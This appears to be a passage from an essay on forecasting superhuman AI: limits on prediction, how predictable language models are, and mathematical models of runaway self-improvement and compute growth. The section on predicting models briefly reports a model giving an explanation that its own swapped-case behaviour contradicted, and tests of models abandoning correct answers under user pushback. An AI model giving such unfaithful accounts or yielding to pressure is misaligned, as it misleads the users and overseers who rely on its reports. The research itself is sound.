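Thinking also requires a minimum amount of energy. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. At that temperature, a computer with a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, could erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second, and one using the Sun's entire output could erase at most about 10^47.

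These limits are real but loose. Today's chips use far more than the minimum energy, and a computer can reduce that minimum by running colder or erasing fewer bits. An analyst can be sure that no mind will exceed the limits but can learn very little from them about 2060.

Known physics might also be wrong. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, so we should hesitate to assume that ours is the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. But new theories have to agree with the measurements that supported the old ones. Einstein's relativity replaced Newton's mechanics and gives nearly the same answers for anything moving much slower than light. Yampolskiy's survey also includes the claim that no intelligence should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Chemists understand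 why this fails, so a surprise there is much less likely than one in, say, human psychology.

Chaos limits what even a superhuman mind can predict. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, worked out an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Three disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 centimetres between them. A ball bounces among them without friction. If the ball is slightly off its predicted path, it hits the curved edge of a disk at a different angle, leaves in a different direction, and drifts further from the predicted path before it reaches the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is 5.

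Suppose the initial error is 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom. After twelve bounces it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the middle of one might miss it. Neither more thinking nor much better instruments would help, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain the more precisely its position is fixed. Improving the initial precision a millionfold, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, extends the prediction by fewer than nine bounces.

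*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes Lawrence, who makes a similar point about time series, where uncertainty grows quickly the further ahead one forecasts. He and another critic, Anderson, treat limits on prediction as limits on intelligence.

Capable agents can often avoid having to predict chaos, so that conclusion is too strong. AI Impacts notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at ramps that reliably send it back. The calculation also applies only if nobody touches the ball after launch. A player who could nudge it between bounces could correct the error before it grew. Similarly, a superhuman engineer who couldn't forecast next year's storms could build power lines that withstand them. It might then be quite predictable that the power would stay on, even though chaos would keep anyone from knowing when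 the storms would come.

### Knowing how the system was built

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win, because they had designed it to. In his comment on Vinge, Bostrom hoped that similar reasoning could apply to the world after the singularity. People will create the first superintelligences and can influence their values, so a forecaster might predict that world by working out what the creators will want. This assumes that the creators succeed in giving their systems the values they intend.

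That is less certain for language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Engineers train these models on large amounts of data rather than writing their aims directly, so even the people who built a model have to test it to find out how it behaves. Several recent experiments measure how well outsiders can predict the results.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. For 7,000 pairs of similar questions, five predictor models saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, which might describe an older patient. Several of the predictors were weaker than the most capable models in the study. They predicted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly 72.5 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent when they could also read its explanation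 of the first answer. Across all the models, reading explanations raised the accuracy of the worst predictor from 65 to 77 per cent and that of the best from 79 to 84 per cent.

In both families of open models, the larger models were easier to predict. Without explanations, the predictors were right about 66 per cent of the time for the smallest Qwen model and 71 per cent for the largest, and Google's Gemma models showed a similar rise. Superior ability therefore does not always make a system harder to predict. The stronger models probably had little opportunity on these questions to use abilities that the predictors lacked, and Vinge's principle applies where such abilities decide the answer.

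About 8 per cent of GPT-5.2's explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that the ordinary explanations of two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain why their results differ.

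Explanations helped people less than they helped the predictor models in Mayne and colleagues' study. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted how GPT-4, a model from 2023, would answer altered versions of general-knowledge questions. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time without its explanations and 63.4 per cent with them, a difference that may be due to chance in such a small study. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their results justified.

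Asking a model what it would do works even less well. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared how 12 model configurations behaved in nine tests with each model's predictions about itself. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back. The average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. The average behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour much better, with a correlation of 0.53.

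The best way to predict how a new model will behave may be to look at similar ones, but this works only while the new model resembles them. A mind unlike anything before it would have no useful comparison group. Even in one test of how existing models follow rules while carrying out tasks for customers, the models behaved so differently that the average behaviour of the others did not help predict a given model's.

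Chess offers a closer test of whether people can learn to predict a superior mind. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its internal workings for ideas missing from human play and chose positions that illustrated them. In one, most players would continue attacking by capturing a pawn with a rook, while AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. Four top grandmasters tried to solve such positions and then studied AlphaZero's choices. Afterward, all four were better at finding its moves in new positions.

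The grandmasters could predict more of AlphaZero's moves because they had learned some of what it knew, as Vinge's principle requires. They were also among the best players in the world, and Schut and colleagues had kept only the ideas that a second AI system could learn from examples. It is still unknown how much of AlphaZero's play no human could learn.

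## Whether AI that improves AI would produce runaway growth

Whether Good's loop runs away depends on how much better each new machine is and how long it takes to build. These two quantities also determine how much superhuman AI arriving in 2035 would change a forecast for 2060. If AI improved slowly after 2035, an analyst could treat it as a large addition to the world's supply of physicists. If it improved a millionfold by 2037, an estimate based on the AI of 2035 would be of little use.

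### The growth equation

Most mathematical models of the feedback loop relate the speed of improvement to the level that AI has already reached. If A is the capability of AI systems at some moment, the standard equation is

dA/dt = k × A^r

where dA/dt is the rate at which capability rises, k sets the overall pace, and r describes how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. When r is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the speed of improvement, so capability keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year. When r is exactly 1, the percentage stays constant and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the percentage itself rises as capability does, and A becomes infinite on a finite date. Mathematicians call this date a finite-time singularity, and they call the growth that leads to it hyperbolic.

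Suppose r = 2, k = 0.5 a year, and capability A starts at 1. The solution is A = 2/(2 − t), with t in years. Capability reaches 2 after one year, 4 after eighteen months and 8 after twenty-one months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and A becomes infinite at two years. With the same k and starting capability, smaller values of r can give much slower growth.

| r | After 1 year | After 18 months | After 2 years | After 10 years |
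|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 12 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | infinite | – |

Even when r is above 1, growth can take a long time to become infinite. It takes twenty years with r = 1.1 and two hundred with r = 1.01.

In ordinary industries r is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how economists get values above 1 for AI. They start from Charles Jones's model of innovation, in which progress depends on the number of researchers and on what people have already discovered. If the researchers are AI systems, a more efficient system lets the same chips run more copies of it, so each advance enlarges the workforce that makes the next one. The exponent becomes r = 1 + λ − β, where λ, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel without duplicating effort, and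 β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β. Ord points out that this is a model of an explosion in labour, since it adds more researchers of the same quality. Smarter researchers would presumably add to the effect.

### What the infinity means

Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes capability will become infinite. Researchers expect the equation to stop describing the world before then, much as an exponential describes bacteria in a dish only until the food runs out. In the example with r = 2, capability one day before the two years are up is 730 times its starting value. If a physical or practical limit held capability to 100 times its starting value, growth would reach that limit about a week before the date at which the equation gives infinity. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and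 colleagues (2026) expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape long before the singularity, but say the point where this would happen in AI research is unknown.

This differs from the event-horizon claim. The equation gives a definite capability for every moment before the date, so it can hardly show that this period is unpredictable. It gives no meaningful value at the date, which is a reason to look for a better equation. The growth that follows might be as easy to describe as an exponential or a plateau.

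Sometimes the infinity comes only from the choice of measure. Suppose an engineer rates a system by the average number of questions it answers per mistake. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time scores 100, one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time scores 1,000, and one that is always right scores infinity, which means only that it makes no mistakes. Ord thinks the same could happen to the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress used by the research group METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes in half of its attempts. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect performance on the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but the system might still learn more slowly than a person or lack originality. Ord compares this with the infinity that Karl Schwarzschild's equations of 1916 produced at the event horizon of a black hole, which physicists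 needed decades to trace to the choice of coordinates.

### A population forecast for 13 November 2026

Forecasters have already applied hyperbolic growth to a real quantity and lived to see its date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday* in the journal *Science*. They fitted estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years with the formula

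N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero, and the population infinity, at t = 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026. In terms of the growth equation, this is almost exactly the case r = 2, in which the percentage growth rate is proportional to the population. The economist Michael Kremer found roughly the same relation in 1993, in population estimates going back a million years.

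The world had about 8.3 billion people on that Friday, when the formula predicted an infinite population. The formula had been fairly accurate for several decades. It gives 2.8 billion for 1960 and 5.0 billion for 1990, when the actual figures were about 3.0 and 5.3 billion. Its predictions rose above the actual population in the mid-1990s, and by 2020 it gave nearly 27 billion, compared with an actual 7.9 billion.

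The failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate. To stay on the curve, population growth would have had to rise from about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. For most of history, a larger population had produced more inventions and more food, which allowed more children to survive. Then incomes rose, girls stayed in school longer and contraception spread, and people chose smaller families. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two now. The feedback loop behind the curve broke because greater wealth no longer led to more people.

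The infinity was only a property of the formula, and demographers can forecast the population of 2027 about as well as they could forecast that of 2026. The formula did capture the speeding up of growth over the two thousand years it was fitted to, which an exponential would have missed. Population size alone would have made the formula look sound until the 1990s, but checking the growth rate could have revealed that it was failing by the end of the 1970s. Forecasts of runaway growth from AI can also be checked against the growth rate.

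### Growth that comes in rounds

Ord's main results concern when a model of self-improving AI has a finite-time singularity. In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential produces one, but Ord shows that this isn't true in general by replacing A^r with an arbitrary function f(A). The time needed to rise by a small step in A is the size of the step divided by the speed at that level. Adding up these times over all levels gives the time needed to reach infinity, and there is a singularity if and only if this total is finite.

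For example, let dA/dt = A × log A, using natural logarithms and years, and let capability start at 2. It is then about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. This growth outruns every exponential, but capability is still finite on every date. Such growth could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of how many colleagues it has. Kurzweil proposed the same form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. However, raising the logarithm to a power of just 1.01 would make capability infinite in a finite time.

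Whether growth runs away is much less sensitive to a model's assumptions once the model includes time for each improvement to take effect. Differential equations treat feedback as continuous, but an AI company designs a system and trains it before using it to help design the next. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own speaker. The sound grows in steps because it has to cross the room before it can be amplified again. At thirty metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, so treating the growth as continuous introduces little error, but a step in AI development may last months or years.

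If every round of improvement takes the same time, no finite-time singularity is possible, however large the improvements are, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. In the example with r = 2, suppose AI improves once a year, and each time capability A rises by 0.5 × A². Starting from 1, capability is 1.5 after one year and about 2.6 after two, when the continuous version becomes infinite. It reaches about 6 after three years, 24 after four, 324 after five and 53,000 after six. This growth is still faster than exponential.

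A singularity therefore requires the rounds to get shorter. Ord calls the time one AI system takes to produce its successor the generation time. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example of how shrinking rounds lead to a singularity. Genewein and colleagues credit him with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth in self-improving AI, in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research that keeps it doubling. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the second takes one year. The third takes half a year and the fourth three months. Because 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, and computing speed would then be infinite.

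A singularity requires the generation time to shrink fast enough. If the rounds lasted two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on (two years divided by the number of the round), their lengths would also approach zero, but the total time would have no upper limit. The first ten rounds would take nearly six years and the first thousand about fifteen. Only finitely many rounds would be complete on any date, so there would be no singularity.

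Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Adding just one unit of capability per generation is therefore enough when the generation times have a finite sum, while even multiplying capability by an astronomically growing factor each generation is not enough when they don't. Shortening the generations matters far more than enlarging the improvements, which one would not guess from the continuous equation.

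In practice the rounds probably cannot shrink to nothing. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the first stage of a model's training takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but those gains probably run out quickly unless the underlying model also changes. If Solomonoff's rounds could not fall below one month, the doublings would take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and then a month each. Computing speed would reach 32 times its initial level in just under four years, then grow exponentially, by a factor of about four thousand a year.

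Ord finds a sequence like this quite plausible. Progress begins at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then speeds up as AI shortens the generation time. It settles into a faster exponential once the generation time reaches its minimum, and levels off as capability nears some ceiling. Only the second of these four phases is faster than exponential. The ceiling might be well below the limits of intelligence itself, since a shortage of training data or the design of the first systems could stop the process early.

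Self-improvement could still be fast. If AI made its own development ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade of progress in AI. That would matter more for the fusion forecast than whether an equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord's argument shows that a runaway process need not reach a particular moment after which no model applies. It also shows why a few years of data cannot settle whether growth will be singular. Monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent would be alarming, but if they kept rising by ten percentage points a month, there would be no singularity. A process that looks slow for a while can also speed up later.

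### One more point of capability

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress is now in self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. This condition is weaker than a singularity and easier to measure, and it can be temporary.

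They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (research gained per point) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

The first quantity compares the growth of research effort with the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a given level of capability requires less computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. They estimate the third quantity at about 6.5, based on the historical relation between compute and scores. The condition becomes 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x, the research gained per point, must exceed about 0.15.

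Raising the index by one point takes algorithms that are about 15 per cent more efficient. With a return of 1, keeping a steady pace also takes about 15 per cent more research effort for each new point, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. So far companies have supplied much of that extra effort by hiring people and buying chips. If each new point by itself made AI research about 15 per cent more productive, progress would keep the same pace without more people or chips, and a larger gain would speed it up. Yudkowsky's nuclear chain reaction has the same kind of threshold.

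Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain per point by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its programming tool Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one influential experiment found that it slowed them down. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

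Most of the obvious corrections to the 9 per cent figure would lower it. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points. Research also uses chips, so total research effort rises by less than the engineers' speed-up. The fourfold figure comes from the system card (the safety report published with a model) for a third model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it does not match the 16-point gap exactly.

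But 9 per cent is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If it had climbed steadily from 3 per cent to 15 per cent over those 16 points, the average would still be 9 per cent, but the gain from the latest point would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. The return of 1 depends on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold growth for the whole process of building a model. Using that figure raises the return to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. If research effort has recently grown faster than threefold a year, as it may have since companies began using AI heavily in their own work, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation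 is a good guide to what one would have to measure, but it is weak evidence that the threshold is still some way off.

### Compute as a bottleneck

The calculation also leaves open what happens if the supply of AI researchers grows but the supply of chips does not. Researchers test ideas by training models, so a laboratory's million AI scientists might all end up waiting for the same computers. Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits progress.

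Parker Whitfill, who also worked on the paper with Cunningham, had tried to estimate this number a year earlier with Wu in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They show that if the number is above 1, AI that fully replaces human researchers can produce an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, provided that ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, total research effort levels off no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could have caused one on their own, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

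One study used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years. If compute can easily substitute for researchers, the companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. The companies did so, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58.

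However, the largest models also grew enormously, and researchers in 2024 might learn little about a large model from an experiment that was useful for a small one in 2016. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that more thinking is useless without more large experiments. The same data support either conclusion, depending on whether researchers can learn about large models from small experiments.

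The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year spent one-third as much on it as on training its models, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs 10 per cent. An error in the ratio would matter only if the true ratio had changed over time, but nobody knows whether it did. The favourable estimate is also fragile, dropping to 1.49 when the data start in 2020 and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the decisive threshold in their theory, although it is too close to 1 to show that the true value is below it.

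Bottlenecks can also arise inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model that relies on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the compute, making that one a thousand times more efficient slightly less than doubles the efficiency of the whole. Anyone measuring the improved process would see what looked like the start of an explosion, but the growth would then stall. They expect such growth spurts because AI is better at improving things that a computer can check quickly, such as the speed of a program, than at improving the basic design of a model. An acceleration might likewise be confined to programming, mathematics and similar work, and affect most of the economy, or a fusion laboratory, much less.

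### What the laboratories report

The companies building these systems have the best data, and most of the figures they have released show increases. Cunningham and colleagues collect several. At Anthropic, the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The company also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal programming had grown a hundredfold in six months.

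These figures are clearer evidence of growing AI use than of faster progress. AI can write eight times as many lines without producing eight times as many useful ideas. OpenAI's share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it must have been at most 1 per cent six months earlier, and nobody outside the company knows what it is now. The comparison of research choices is the most relevant, because sceptics expect AI to lack judgement about which experiments to run, but Anthropic conducted that test on its own model.

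In May 2026 Clark put a 60 per cent chance on an AI system being able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Forecasters in a METR study in August 2025 gave lower odds to a related event, a tripling by 2029 of the pace at which effective compute (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, 8 per cent. An AI could build its successor unaided without tripling the pace of progress if it needed as much time and as many chips as people do.

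The most recent evidence is a safety rating in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, dated 17 November 2026. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model released outside the company to meet OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI defined "High" as helping as much as giving every one of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It defined the next level, "Critical", as either fully automated AI research or a sustained pace at which a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

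Giving every researcher an assistant is a large gain, but the 15 per cent condition concerns how much more a slightly better model would add, which the rating does not measure. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI, because outsiders have almost no data on how much goes to running AI. Ord proposes that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times. Outsiders could then see any acceleration as it happened, because the times would fall from one model to the next. If the times stopped falling, that would be the first sign of the floor.

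## How exponential growth in compute shortens a schedule set in calendar years

Companies buy more and better chips every year, so compute is growing exponentially whether or not AI ever speeds up its own development. If AI running on those chips can do scientific research, a forecaster who assumes research effort will stay at today's level will predict dates that are too late. A short formula gives the size of this error, which depends much more on how quickly research gets harder than on how quickly compute grows.

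### The schedule formula

Suppose a research programme would take W years if effort stayed at today's level. Count today's effort as 1, so that the programme needs W units of work. If effort grows at a continuous rate g, it reaches e^(gt) after t years, and the work completed by year T is the area under that curve:

work completed = (e^(gT) − 1) / g

The programme finishes when this equals W. Solving for T gives

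T = ln(1 + gW) / g

Here g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so g is 1.386 if effort quadruples each year and 0.693 if it doubles. A programme with a hundred years of work left would take about 3.6 years if effort quadruples each year and 6.1 years if it doubles.

Researchers would do most of the work in the final year. Halfway through the 3.6 years, they would have completed only about eight of the hundred years' work, and with a year to go, about 24. A thousand years of work would take only 5.2 years if compute quadrupled every year, so two advances that a forecaster had placed nine centuries apart would arrive within two years of each other. Short programmes gain much less, since one year of work would still take seven and a half months.

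These results assume that growth continues until the work is finished. If effort instead quadruples each year for two years and then stays at sixteen times today's level, researchers complete 10.8 years' worth of work at today's rate before growth stops. The remaining 89.2 take 5.6 years at the new level, for a total of 7.6 years. If effort doubles each year and stops at the same ceiling after four years, the programme takes 8.9 years. Even an overnight jump to sixteen times today's effort would leave 6.25 years of work, so the growth rate makes little difference when the ceiling is low.

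The formula also assumes that doubling the effort doubles the progress, but researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's results. If quadrupling their effort only doubled their progress, fourfold growth would have the effect of twofold growth, and the programme would take 6.1 years instead of 3.6.

### When each step is harder than the last

The strongest reply to the formula is that research gets harder as it advances. Let x be the number of years of the original schedule that researchers have completed, and suppose that a step at x takes e^(kx) times as much effort as a step today. The speed of progress is effort divided by difficulty:

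dx/dt = e^(gt) / e^(kx)

If k equals g, the two exponentials cancel, so the speed is always 1 and the solution is x = t. Researchers then complete one scheduled year in each calendar year, and the programme takes the full hundred years even though effort grows exponentially.

For other values of k, the time needed is

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × (e^(kW) − 1)/k)

This is the schedule formula with W replaced by (e^(kW) − 1)/k, the total work measured in years of today's effort. The table shows how long a hundred-year schedule would take under each assumption.

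| Assumption | Effort quadruples yearly | Effort doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling, constant difficulty | 3.6 years | 6.1 years |
| Growth stops at 16 times today's effort | 7.6 years | 8.9 years |
| Progress rises with the square root of effort | 6.1 years | 10.3 years |
| Difficulty rises half as fast as effort | 50.5 years | 51 years |
| Difficulty rises as fast as effort | 100 years | 100 years |

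With fourfold growth, the last row implies that the programme needs about 10^60 years of work at today's effort. Some goals may be that hard. But the difficulty of a scientific problem doesn't depend on how many chips companies buy, so there is no general reason for difficulty to rise at exactly the rate that cancels the growth in computing power. To find out whether it does, we would have to look at the history of research, and the answer partly depends on how people measure progress.

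### Harder ideas in existing research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares research effort with its results in several industries. For computer chips, it adds up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divides the total by the wages of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could hire. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35 per cent a year. Each researcher therefore contributed an eighteenth as much to that growth rate in 2014 as in 1971. The fall is 8-fold using the most conservative measure of research spending, and 347-fold using Intel's spending alone.

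Research has also become harder in most of the other cases. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by nearly half. Each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. But cancer research had become more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so a field can get easier for a while before it gets harder.

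This looks much like the last row of the table, with rising effort producing steady progress at best. But research effort in these cases grew by only a few per cent a year, and so did difficulty. In the economy-wide figures, research productivity fell by 5.3 per cent a year. If k equals that rate, a century of progress at today's pace would need about 3,800 years of work at today's effort. Quadrupling effort every year would still complete it in 6.2 years, and doubling effort every year would complete it in 11.3.

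Jones's model of innovation, which Bloom and colleagues favour, has the same implication. In the long run, the growth rate of technology equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β, which measures how quickly research gets harder. They estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. Steady percentage growth therefore requires research effort to rise by about 15 per cent with each doubling of chip technology, and more than tenfold with each doubling of technology across the economy. In both cases, faster growth in research effort produces faster progress.

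The 6.2-year figure is unreliable because nobody has observed research effort quadrupling every year across an economy. Bloom and colleagues leave duplication out of their main estimates, partly because research grew gradually, and they accept that trying to double research within one year could cause a lot of duplication. Their measure of effort also counts spending on people, equipment and materials in the proportions that laboratories chose, so adding compute alone might do much less. Rising difficulty has not historically been steep enough to cancel very fast growth in research effort, but that history can't establish that more compute amounts to more research effort.

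### Fivefold compute and a straight line

AI is the best recent example of exponential inputs producing linear progress. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. According to its *Trends in AI*, the best score on Epoch's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year over roughly the last two years. An earlier Epoch analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gave about 15 points a year up to December 2025. It also found that the rate had nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason through problems before answering. The rate of progress therefore depends on more than the fivefold growth in compute.

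A programme that aimed to gain another 1,400 points on this index would need a century at the present rate, despite the growth in compute. This is because the index gains about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), according to an estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which would raise the index by 15 points a year. That is close to the rate Epoch reports, partly because the 6.5 figure was itself estimated from past compute and scores.

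An index with this property resembles the decibel scale, on which each ten-decibel step multiplies the power of a sound by ten. When such an index rises steadily, usefulness can be growing at an accelerating or a slowing rate. Suppose a task has fifty steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task 0.5 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent about 95 per cent of the time. Each improvement cuts errors tenfold, so a logarithmic index would show two equal gains, but a user would see the system go from useless to useful and then improve by a smaller amount.

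The index also tracks only the best model, not how many copies people can afford to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Laboratories could then do far more research with AI even if the index stopped rising, provided present systems were good enough for the work.

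The most direct measure would be how much more research each additional point on the index makes possible. Technical workers in METR's survey reported productivity gains equivalent to 2 to 4 per cent per point. If these gains continued at 14 points a year and applied to every part of research, research effort would grow by 32 to 73 per cent a year, and a hundred years of work would take between 7 and 12 years. Both conditions are generous, since the workers were reporting on their own mostly computer-based work, but linear growth in the index could still mean exponential growth in research.

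### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that evolution, both biological and technological, speeds up exponentially because it uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones. Each method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, and a new one replaces it. Kurzweil also expected the rate of exponential growth to increase, because success in a field attracts more resources.

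Kurzweil applied the rule to a forecast of this kind. A Nobel laureate on a panel had dismissed concerns about self-replicating nanomachines, saying nobody would see them for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that they were a hundred years away at the current rate of progress. But he said the rate was doubling every decade, so a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years, and the twenty-first century would bring roughly twenty thousand years of progress.

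With a doubling every decade, the schedule formula gives 30 years for the first century of progress and about 14,800 years of progress by 2100. Kurzweil's figures come from crediting each decade with the speed reached at its end. Ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times give exactly a hundred years of progress in 25, and continuing for the whole century gives 20,460. His assumption that growth itself accelerates would also shorten the schedule, so the rounding may not matter to him. In *Reinventing humanity* he attached dates to the schedule, with "20 years" of progress at the rate of 2000 arriving by 2014 and the same amount again in the following seven years.

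The law's weakness is that Kurzweil never defined a year of progress in a way that would let others count how many had passed. His best evidence is the price of computing, which he plotted for 49 machines from the twentieth century. He found that speed per dollar doubled every three years before 1950 and every year by 2001. Genewein and colleagues, however, found that it improved by a fairly steady factor of 1.5 a year over six decades, doubling about every twenty months. If the unit is instead economic productivity, Bloom and colleagues' data contradict the law. A pace that doubled every decade would have risen 128-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, but productivity growth fell by nearly half. The 25 years have now passed, and nobody has built the kind of free-living nanomachines the panel was discussing.

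### When a later start finishes first

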